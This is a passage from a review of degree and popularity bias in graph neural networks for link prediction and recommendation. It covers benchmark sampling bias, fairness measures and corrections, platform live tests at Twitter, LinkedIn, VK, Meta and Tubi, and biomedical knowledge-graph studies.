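An item with $d_i$ interactions contributes $d_i$ terms to the loss, and message passing multiplies each term by about $\sqrt{d_i}$. An item with 100 interactions therefore has about 125 times the influence of an item with 4, whereas the number of interactions alone would give it 25 times the influence. Training moves users' representations towards popular items, which raises those items' scores, and further layers extend the effect to users several steps away.

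The exponent is probably too high for a trained model. The derivation ignores a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident about a link, and models tend to be more confident about popular items. It also assumes that the remaining terms are about the same size for all items. The researchers found that these terms varied much less with degree than the full expression did.

Their correction, DAP, adjusts a trained model without retraining it. After each layer, it groups nodes with similar representations into clusters. For each node v, it averages the representations of the higher-degree nodes in the same cluster, $\vartheta_H$, and of the lower-degree nodes, $\vartheta_L$, and subtracts a share of both:

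$$\hat{e}_v = e_v - \alpha\, M(e_v, \vartheta_H)\,\vartheta_H - \beta\, M(e_v, \vartheta_L)\,\vartheta_L$$

$M$ measures similarity, so a node that closely resembles the popular nodes in its cluster changes most. The settings α and β control the strength of the correction.

The table gives recall in percent, first for all items and then for tail items. Chen and colleagues adapted Tail-GNN, the method for low-degree nodes described earlier, to recommendation. BxQuAD reorders a finished list to include more tail items.

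| Method | Gowalla | Yelp | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 18.2 / 4.3 | 6.3 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 0.9 |
| Tail-GNN | 16.5 / 6.3 | 5.7 / 1.5 | 3.7 / 1.5 |
| BxQuAD | 13.8 / 6.9 | 5.5 / 2.1 | 3.9 / 1.6 |
| DAP, tuned for all items | 18.3 / 5.4 | 6.3 / 1.4 | 4.4 / 1.3 |
| DAP, tuned for tail items | 16.7 / 7.1 | 5.6 / 2.2 | 4.1 / 1.7 |

When tuned for all items, DAP raised recall for tail items by a quarter to a half without lowering overall recall. Larger gains for tail items came with lower overall recall on two of the three datasets. On Gowalla, tuning for tail items raised their recall by 63% and cut overall recall by 8%. Some such trade-off is hard to avoid when the recommendation list has a fixed length.

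Stronger corrections eventually lowered overall recall, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that popularity bias is not entirely harmful. Some items are popular because people like them. But the held-out choices are a biased standard for measuring recall, because people can choose only items they have come across, and popular items are easier to come across. Chen and colleagues say feedback between users and the system makes the bias worse in practice, but their experiments do not simulate this feedback.

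### A benchmark that rewards counting edges

The usual test of link prediction has a degree bias. Researchers hide some of a network's edges, draw an equal number of unlinked pairs at random, and use the AUC to measure how well a method distinguishes the hidden edges from the unlinked pairs. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a method can do well on this test using only node degree.

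A node with k edges appears k times in the list of edges, so a randomly chosen edge is k times as likely to include it as to include a node with one edge. If $p(k)$ is the share of nodes with degree k, the share among the ends of hidden edges is

$$p_{\text{edge}}(k) = \frac{k\,p(k)}{\langle k \rangle}$$

where $\langle k \rangle$ is the average degree. In the unlinked pairs, the share is close to $p(k)$.

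For example, the earlier graph of 100 nodes and 200 edges has five hubs with 40 edges each. At most ten edges can join two hubs, so at least 190 of the 200 edges (95%) involve a hub, compared with about 6% of the unlinked pairs. A method that checks only whether a pair contains a hub would therefore have an AUC of at least 0.94.

Aiyappa and colleagues tested 26 methods on 90 networks. One of them, called preferential attachment, simply multiplies the two nodes' degrees. It had an average AUC of 0.83 and came 13th, ahead of many far more sophisticated methods. They also calculated its expected score when degrees follow a log-normal distribution, a common approximation for real networks. Their integral simplifies to

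$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of degree and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The AUC is 0.69 when σ is 0.5, 0.84 when σ is 1 and 0.98 when σ is 2. The more unequal the degrees, the less a high score on the test shows that a method has learned anything else.

To correct the test, researchers draw both nodes of each unlinked pair from a list in which every node appears once for each of its edges. They discard the pair if the nodes are the same or already share an edge. High-degree nodes are then about as common among the unlinked pairs as among the hidden edges.

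On this test, preferential attachment fell to last place, with an average AUC of 0.54. The GCN rose from 14th to second and DeepWalk from 21st to seventh, while GIN, another GNN, fell from ninth to 20th. The graph attention network was among the best on both tests.

Aiyappa and colleagues compared both tests with a recommendation task, in which each method picked 50 candidates for every node from the whole network. The corrected test's ranking of the methods was closer to the recommendation task's ranking. This supports using the corrected test to choose a recommender, even though it penalises methods for using degree. A forecast of which pairs will link next may still need degree, which could be real evidence about future links.

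The same sampling also affects training, because GNNs commonly learn link prediction by distinguishing real edges from random unlinked pairs. Aiyappa and colleagues trained several GNNs with both uncorrected and corrected unlinked pairs, then used the representations to find communities in artificial networks of 3,000 nodes. GNNs trained on the corrected pairs generally found the communities more accurately, and the advantage was greater when degrees were more unequal.

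This suggests a second reason for the scores in *Networked Inequality*. The symmetric filter encodes degree in a node's representation, and using degree lowers the loss in ordinary training. Plain averaging largely removes degree from the representation, so a model is less able to learn to use it. Testing a GCN with the symmetric filter and corrected training pairs would help separate the two causes, but neither study reports how such a model's scores vary with degree.

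Aiyappa and colleagues warn that the standard test encourages developers to choose algorithms that make well-connected people and papers even better connected. Like the other warnings about feedback, this is an inference, because they measured which methods the test favours and did not follow a network as it grew.

### Varying the structure of artificial networks

The two studies from 2026 show that a network's structure matters for fairness when the data record sensitive groups. Neither study measures bias in networks whose data don't record such groups.

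*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* asks whether homophily alone explains unfair link prediction between groups. The researchers generated artificial networks modelled on three real ones: political blogs (left or right wing), Facebook friendships (gender) and scientific collaborations (gender). Each network grows one node at a time. In the basic version, the chance that a newcomer links to an existing node v is proportional to

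$$d_v + \mathbf{1}[\text{same group}]\,\big(e^{\beta} - 1\big)$$

The bracket is 1 if both nodes belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. At β = 0, newcomers choose nodes by degree alone. At β = 2, a node in the newcomer's own group with one link is as likely to be chosen as a node in the other group with about seven. For friendships and collaborations, newcomers instead choose one contact this way and then link mainly to nodes near that contact.

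The researchers varied β and the relative sizes of the two groups. For six fairness-aware methods, they used 16 values of each, which gave 256 networks for each of the three cases. Each method recommended ten new links per node. Fairness varied significantly more across the networks than accuracy did, for every method and in every case. A developer who finds that a fairness method works well on one or two networks could therefore still have little idea how fair it will be on another.

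No method was reliably fair across the networks. In the collaboration networks, only DeBayes clearly improved both of the study's fairness measures, which compare links within groups with links between them. The researchers attribute its success to a step that removes the influence of degree at prediction time. They did not test DeBayes without that step, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

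The experiments covered three ordinary methods, including a GCN, with 1,024 networks per case and 14 measures of structure. These measures include differences between the groups in degree, closeness to other nodes and access to information. A statistical model that used all 14 explained more than 90% of the variation in fairness. Assortativity, a standard measure of homophily, explained at least 81% as much variation on its own as the full model did.

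The researchers then adjusted for assortativity and found that other measures were still associated with fairness. Networks with more structural inequality had larger gaps in how often methods recommended links within and between groups. The direction of the association with the gap in how often methods found real links varied with the method and the network.

The study shows that something other than homophily matters, but it cannot firmly identify which structural feature is responsible. Within each case, the networks differ only in two settings and by chance, so the 14 measures mostly reflect the same two causes. Homophily depends largely on β, so after adjusting for homophily, the main remaining difference is the size of the minority. An association with, say, the diversity of people's neighbours may therefore be an effect of group size.

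### K-hop fairness

In *k-hop Fairness*, three of the same researchers, Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), propose a measure that takes distance into account. They object to the usual approach, dyadic fairness, which compares predicted links within groups with predicted links between groups across the whole network. A model can satisfy it most easily by predicting more links between groups where they already mix, but people in segregated parts of the network then gain nothing.

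Their measure compares predictions for pairs that are exactly k hops apart. For node v, let $N_k(v)$ be the nodes at that distance and $p_{vu}$ the predicted probability of a link to node u. The node's exposure to group s is

$$f_s^{(k)}(v) = \frac{1}{|N_k(v)|}\sum_{u \in N_k(v)} p_{vu}\,\mathbf{1}[u \in s]$$

The exposure of group a to group s is the average over the members of a that have at least one node at distance k:

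$$\phi_{a \to s}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|V_a^{(k)}|}\sum_{v \in V_a^{(k)}} f_s^{(k)}(v)$$

Every member counts equally, however many connections they have. The k-hop fairness gap is the largest difference between any two groups in their exposure to the same group:

$$\mathrm{NF}^{(k)} = \max_s\ \max_{a \neq b}\ \big|\phi_{a \to s}^{(k)} - \phi_{b \to s}^{(k)}\big|$$

The k-hop structural bias, $\mathrm{NB}^{(k)}$, is the same formula with every $p_{vu}$ set to 1, so it does not depend on a model. It compares the make-up of the groups' neighbourhoods.

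Two small graphs illustrate why distance matters. Both contain a blue node linked to a red one. In graph A, each of these two also has five blue and five red neighbours, with no other links. In graph B, the blue node also has five blue neighbours, each linked to one red node of its own. The red node also has five red neighbours, each linked to one blue node of its own.

| | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
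| Edges between nodes of the same colour | 10 | 10 |
| Edges between nodes of different colours | 11 | 11 |
| Structural bias at 1 hop | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Structural bias at 2 hops | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Structural bias at 3 hops | 0 | 0.64 |

A measure that only counts types of edge, such as assortativity, has the same value for both graphs, but the k-hop measure has different values. In graph B, the direct neighbours of a blue node are on average 30% blue, while those of a red node are 70% blue. This difference is listed in the table as 0.39.

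Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, it cannot distinguish segregation from its opposite. In graph B, each colour is surrounded mainly by the other, but a graph in which each colour was surrounded mainly by its own would get the same value.

On five networks, Marey and colleagues found that ordinary models usually had the largest fairness gaps at the distances with the most structural bias. Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. If a model gave every pair at distance $k$ the same probability $p$, the fairness gap would be $p$ times the structural bias.

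### A correction for one distance at a time

The correction adjusts a trained model's predictions. If $P$ is the matrix of predicted probabilities and $D^{(k)}$ has a 1 for each pair exactly k hops apart and a 0 elsewhere, the new predictions are

$$P' = \mathrm{clip}\big(P + U \odot D^{(k)}\big)$$

where clip keeps every value between 0 and 1. An optimiser chooses the adjustments $U$ to minimise

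$$\mathrm{NF}^{(k)}(P') + \alpha\,\lVert U \odot D^{(k)} \rVert_F$$

The second term limits how far the predictions move, and α sets its weight. Pairs at other distances keep their original predictions, so the correction cannot widen the gaps there.

The table gives results for a GCN. The groups are political sides in the blog network, regions in Pokec, research fields in CiteSeer and genders in the Facebook network.

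| Network | Hops | Gap before | Gap after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 1 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Political blogs | 2 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Political blogs | 4 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Pokec | 2 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| CiteSeer | 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Facebook | 2 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The large improvement at one hop has no downside, but it does not affect recommendations in practice, because the correction there changes scores only for pairs of nodes that already share an edge in the training graph.

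At two hops, the correction can make predictions much worse. AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.61 on the political blogs and to chance on CiteSeer. New links often join two nodes with a common neighbour, so many of the test edges are between nodes two hops apart. These are also the pairs that a social network is most likely to suggest to its members. On the blogs, the correction also raised a standard dyadic measure of unfairness, the difference in scores between real links within groups and real links between groups, from 0.09 to 0.40.

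Levelling down may account for part of the reduction. Setting every prediction at distance k to zero would close the gap completely, and only the second term of the formula discourages this. Marey and colleagues do not report whether the correction mostly raised the scores of less exposed groups or lowered those of other groups.

How much the correction lowers AUC also depends on the base model. With Node2vec in place of the GCN, the two-hop correction cut the gap on Pokec from 0.26 to 0.06 and lowered AUC only from 0.79 to 0.77. On CiteSeer, it cut the gap from 0.39 to 0.06 and lowered AUC from 0.74 to 0.72. On the political blogs, Graphair, an earlier method that learns fair representations, had a two-hop gap of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.86. It removed less of the gap than the correction but still predicted links well.

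## Evidence from online platforms and biomedical networks

Outside benchmarks, the best evidence that recommendations favour well-connected people comes from Twitter. In 2010, a new Twitter feature increased the rate at which the most popular accounts gained followers by about 50%, compared with about 15% for most others. That feature did not use a GNN. Companies that do run GNNs have published remedies for poorly connected users and items, but most report live results only for all users combined. Biomedical researchers have found models that rely more on a gene or protein's recorded links than on its biology, but those models were not GNNs either. No field study appears to have directly measured harm from degree bias in a GNN.

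### Twitter's follow recommendations

Twitter launched "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010 and extended it to all users within about a week. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. New links rose from about 7.7 million a day to about 9.5 million, which they reported as a 22% increase.

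They then grouped accounts by how many followers they had 30 days before the launch. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers about 50% faster than before, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them roughly 15% faster. The share of new links that went to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer fell from 75% to 71%.

The feature probably caused these changes, since they were sudden and Twitter released no other major product at the time. But the design does not isolate the effect of follower count, because popular accounts also differ in other ways, such as name recognition.

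The study also had no comparison group without the feature. Su and colleagues cite an earlier study by Daly and colleagues that compared groups of users on IBM's social network SocialBlue. Each group of about 600 people saw suggestions from one of four algorithms. The algorithm that suggested friends of friends gave popular users disproportionate gains.

### Why popular accounts gained more

Twitter's algorithm also relied mainly on friends of friends, meaning accounts that a user's own contacts followed. Su and colleagues model this as a random walk of two steps along follow links. In a random network where each account has a set number of followers, the chance that a suggestion to user i is for account j is approximately

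$$P(i \to j) \approx \frac{d_j}{|E|}$$

where $d_j$ is the number of j's followers and $|E|$ is the total number of follow links. An account with ten times as many followers therefore appears about ten times as often. If users accepted all suggestions at the same rate, every account's following would grow by the same extra percentage.

The same increase in daily growth rate makes a larger relative difference to an account that was growing slowly. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3%. If the feature added 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large accounts would gain followers 50% faster and the small ones 17% faster, which is close to what Su and colleagues measured. Users may also have preferred well-known accounts. In data from October 2015, suggestions for the most popular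 accounts were more than three times as likely as average to lead to a follow.

Su and colleagues call the result "rich get richer", but whether that description fits depends on the measure. In the example, an account with a million followers gains 1,500 a day instead of 1,000, while one with 1,000 followers gains 3.5 instead of 3. The difference in their follower counts therefore grows faster than before. But the smaller account still grows faster in percentage terms, so the ratio of the larger count to the smaller keeps shrinking at about the same pace.

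Four weeks may also be too short to show the full effect. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) found in simulations that friend-of-friend suggestions could reduce inequality in degree at first but increase it substantially later.

### LinkedIn's artificial links

LinkedIn uses GNNs to recommend posts, jobs, contacts and advertisements. *LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company adds artificial links to nodes that have few. LinkedIn connects each of the 30% of nodes with the fewest outgoing links to about 50 similar nodes from the 10% with the most. For members, it measures similarity by comparing a language model's representations of their profiles. The method assumes that people with similar profiles have similar interests.

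The published evidence for this remedy comes from past data. In the model for the main feed, adding the artificial links raised AUC by 0.5%. In advertising, GNN representations of members improved the AUC of a click-prediction model by 0.17% without the artificial links and by 0.28% with them. These figures cover all members, so they do not show whether poorly connected members gained more than others.

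LinkedIn also ran live tests of its GNNs, but these do not isolate the effect of adding artificial links. In an advertising test, for example, click-through rates rose by about 2%, but the GNN used additional real links from other parts of LinkedIn instead.

*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes STAR, a later LinkedIn system that matches members with jobs. STAR combines a GNN with a language model, partly to help members who have not recently looked for work. Before release, Liu, Shen and colleagues compared its accuracy across gender, urgency of job search, seniority and location, and found that accuracy for every group was within an acceptable range. They do not list a comparison by number of connections.

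### Live tests at VK, Meta and Tubi

*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a graph attention network that ranks suggested friends for 194 million users of VK, a Russian social network. In a two-week live test, users added 16% more recommended friends than with the previous system. The paper does not report which users gained those friends.

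One offline result from VK suggests that popularity matters less in practice than benchmarks imply. Ranking candidates only by their number of friends gave an AUC of 0.505, barely better than chance, while the GNN reached 0.628. On the usual link-prediction test, however, a degree-only method averaged 0.83. The comparison is imperfect because VK's candidates had already been chosen by another system, which may have favoured well-connected people.

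VK's GNN has no links for users who joined after its last training run and has not learned anything about them individually, so it relies mainly on basic features such as age and gender. Utushkin and colleagues estimate its accuracy for these users from a version that used only such features, which had an AUC of 0.524. They measured this on the general test data, not on new users, so the estimate is rough.

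At Meta, the most active 5–10% of users get video recommendations from a large language model that searches the network for paths to suitable videos. Everyone else gets them from a small GNN that learns to imitate the language model. *ConnectionMind* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the system brought less popular videos to new users and broke "popularity feedback loops". The paper's only figure for this is a 0.33% increase in exposure, which is not broken down by a video's popularity or a user's activity. The paper also does not report separate live results for the language model and the GNN.

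Tubi, a streaming service, links devices to the titles people watch on them in a graph. Truong, Trenkle and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap*, built a GNN that represents a device by its features and watch history but a title only by its own features, such as genre, cast and synopsis. A new title with no viewers is therefore represented the same way as an established one. In a randomised live test, the GNN promoted new titles 13% faster than a method that compared titles only by their content.

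A new device has no watch history, so Tubi gives it the average representation of devices in the same demographic group. This increased viewing in a live test. But the groups may be based on age and gender, so this remedy for missing links can make recommendations depend on sensitive attributes.

The table gives one or two live-test results for each system.

| System | What it recommends | Change in the live test | Who the figure covers |
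|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, LiGNN | Posts | Daily users who engage with the feed, +0.5% | All users |
| LinkedIn, LiGNN | Contacts | New connections, +2.4% | All users |
| LinkedIn, STAR | Jobs | Applications, +1.5% | All users |
| VK | Friends | Recommended friends added, +16% | All users |
| Meta | Videos | Watch time, +0.43% | All users |
| Tubi | New titles | Total viewing time, +0.10% to +0.42% in four versions | All devices |
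| Tubi | Titles for new devices | Daily viewing time, +0.39% | New devices |

Tubi's tests are the most direct evidence from a live platform that a remedy can help nodes with no links. They compare two ways of handling new titles or devices, rather than new ones with established ones, so they do not isolate the effect of degree. The gains are small, and Truong and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

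### Protein binding and the balance of known results

Drug developers need to know which small molecules, or ligands, bind to which proteins. In *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) examined DeepPurpose, a deep-learning model that predicts binding from a ligand's chemical structure and a protein's sequence. The version they tested was not a GNN and did not pass messages along known binding links.

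Its training data formed a network of 10,416 ligands and 1,391 proteins, in which each link recorded whether a pair binds. For each node, the researchers calculated the share of positive results:

$$\rho_i = \frac{k_i^+}{k_i^+ + k_i^-}$$

where $k_i^+$ is the number of known partners that bind to node i and $k_i^-$ is the number that do not. About 92% of ligands had only positive or only negative results. A model can therefore do well by learning which ligands and proteins usually bind, without learning any chemistry. DeepPurpose seems to have done this, since its predictions for proteins had a rank correlation of 0.94 with $\rho_i$.

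Chatterjee and colleagues then compared DeepPurpose with a model that used only how many positive and negative links each node had. The table shows the AUC of both.

| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Link counts only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Protein and ligand both in the training data | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, known ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Both new | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In another test, they randomly reassigned the chemical structures and protein sequences in the training data while keeping each node's links. DeepPurpose's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. The test separates the effect of the recorded links from that of chemistry, but it does not isolate the effect of degree. A little-studied protein whose only recorded partner binds to it has $\rho_i = 1$, so a model that relies on this share may overestimate its binding. In this dataset, however, well-studied proteins and ligands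 tended to have stronger recorded binding.

AI-Bind adds negative examples by assuming that proteins and ligands seven steps apart in the network do not bind. It also learns about molecules and proteins from much larger collections that contain no binding results. For new proteins and ligands, its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose on the same data.

Chatterjee and colleagues also checked some of AI-Bind's predictions with computer simulations of binding. Of the 84 top-ranked pairs, 74 passed, but the paper's other figures imply that about 23 of the 44 bottom-ranked pairs did too. The simulations therefore support the ranking less strongly than the 74 passes alone would suggest.

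### Adding meaningless links to a gene

A biomedical knowledge graph links genes, diseases, drugs and other entities by several types of relationship. Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, studied models that use such graphs to suggest which genes are associated with a disease. Their main model, TransE, is not a GNN. It learns a list of numbers for each entity and each type of relationship, and scores a possible link by

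$$f(h, r, t) = -\lVert h + r - t \rVert$$

where h represents the disease, r the relationship and t the gene. The score is highest when h + r is close to t.

Bonner and colleagues tested the model TransE on Hetionet, a biomedical graph with about 47,000 entities and 2.2 million links. For all 137 diseases, the score TransE gave a gene's association with the disease rose with the gene's degree. TransE was also much worse at finding true associations for poorly connected genes. In tests on known associations that had been held back, the correct gene had an average rank of about 4,354 if it had fewer than 200 links and about 301 if it had more than 1,000. Four other models showed a similar relationship between degree and score, as did TransE on two other graphs.

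These correlations do not show that using degree is a mistake, because a gene with many functions may really play a part in more diseases. Bonner and colleagues therefore changed the links and retrained the model. They started with the gene TRG, which had a single link and which the model ranked last for both breast cancer and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, an eye disease. Adding random links with no biological meaning moved TRG close to the top for both.

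They also did the reverse with UBC, a gene with about 9,400 links, by redirecting its links at random while keeping their number the same. Its rank for four diseases improved. Before this change, UBC was among the top 100 genes for every disease in Hetionet, although it had only one link to any disease. It is also an unpromising drug target. It helps cells break down and recycle proteins, so interfering with it would probably have many side effects.

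This study comes closest of all to isolating the effect of degree, because it compares the same gene before and after a change to its links. It covers only a few genes and diseases, since each change required about six hours of retraining. It does not show that a GNN would behave the same way. A GNN could use information about the genes themselves, but DeepPurpose had such information about proteins and made little use of it.

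### Little-studied genes and diseases

A gene may have few links because few researchers have studied it. If a model therefore ranks it low, researchers have less reason to study it, and it may continue to have few links. Bonner and colleagues cite a project on rheumatoid arthritis in which experts reviewed the 600 genes that a model ranked highest and chose 55 for experiments. The experts could reject an implausible gene such as UBC during this review, but they would not see a promising gene that the model ranked 4,000th.

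Little-studied diseases have a related problem. Hetionet has 1,159 links for breast cancer, but only 29 for fallopian tube cancer and 22 for Fuchs endothelial dystrophy. For the two rarer diseases, TransE ranked many well-connected genes above genes that its training data linked to the disease. Researchers looking for treatments could therefore get much the same list of well-known genes for a rare disease as for a common one.

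Predictions are even harder for new proteins. DeepPurpose was only modestly better than chance when both the protein and the ligand were new, which is when a prediction would be most useful. The usual test doesn't reveal this weakness because most of its pairs involve proteins and ligands from the training data.

### Documented effects and suggested harms

The Twitter study found an effect on real people, but it is not clear that anyone was worse off. Accounts of every size gained followers faster after the launch, and Su and colleagues did not measure whether smaller accounts lost attention or income. The biomedical studies found errors that models make on existing data, but did not link those errors to an abandoned drug project or a delayed treatment.

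Other harms are still only predictions. Subramonian and colleagues, for example, fear that researchers whose papers are rarely cited may lose recognition. Unfair credit decisions are also a plausible concern, but the link-prediction experiment on bank clients was a benchmark test, not a study of loans that a bank granted or refused.

Companies could measure such harm in the live tests they already run by randomly assigning users to a GNN with or without a degree correction, then comparing results for users who started with few connections. But recommending one person more often leaves less room for others, so a correction could affect users in both groups and make a simple comparison between them misleading.
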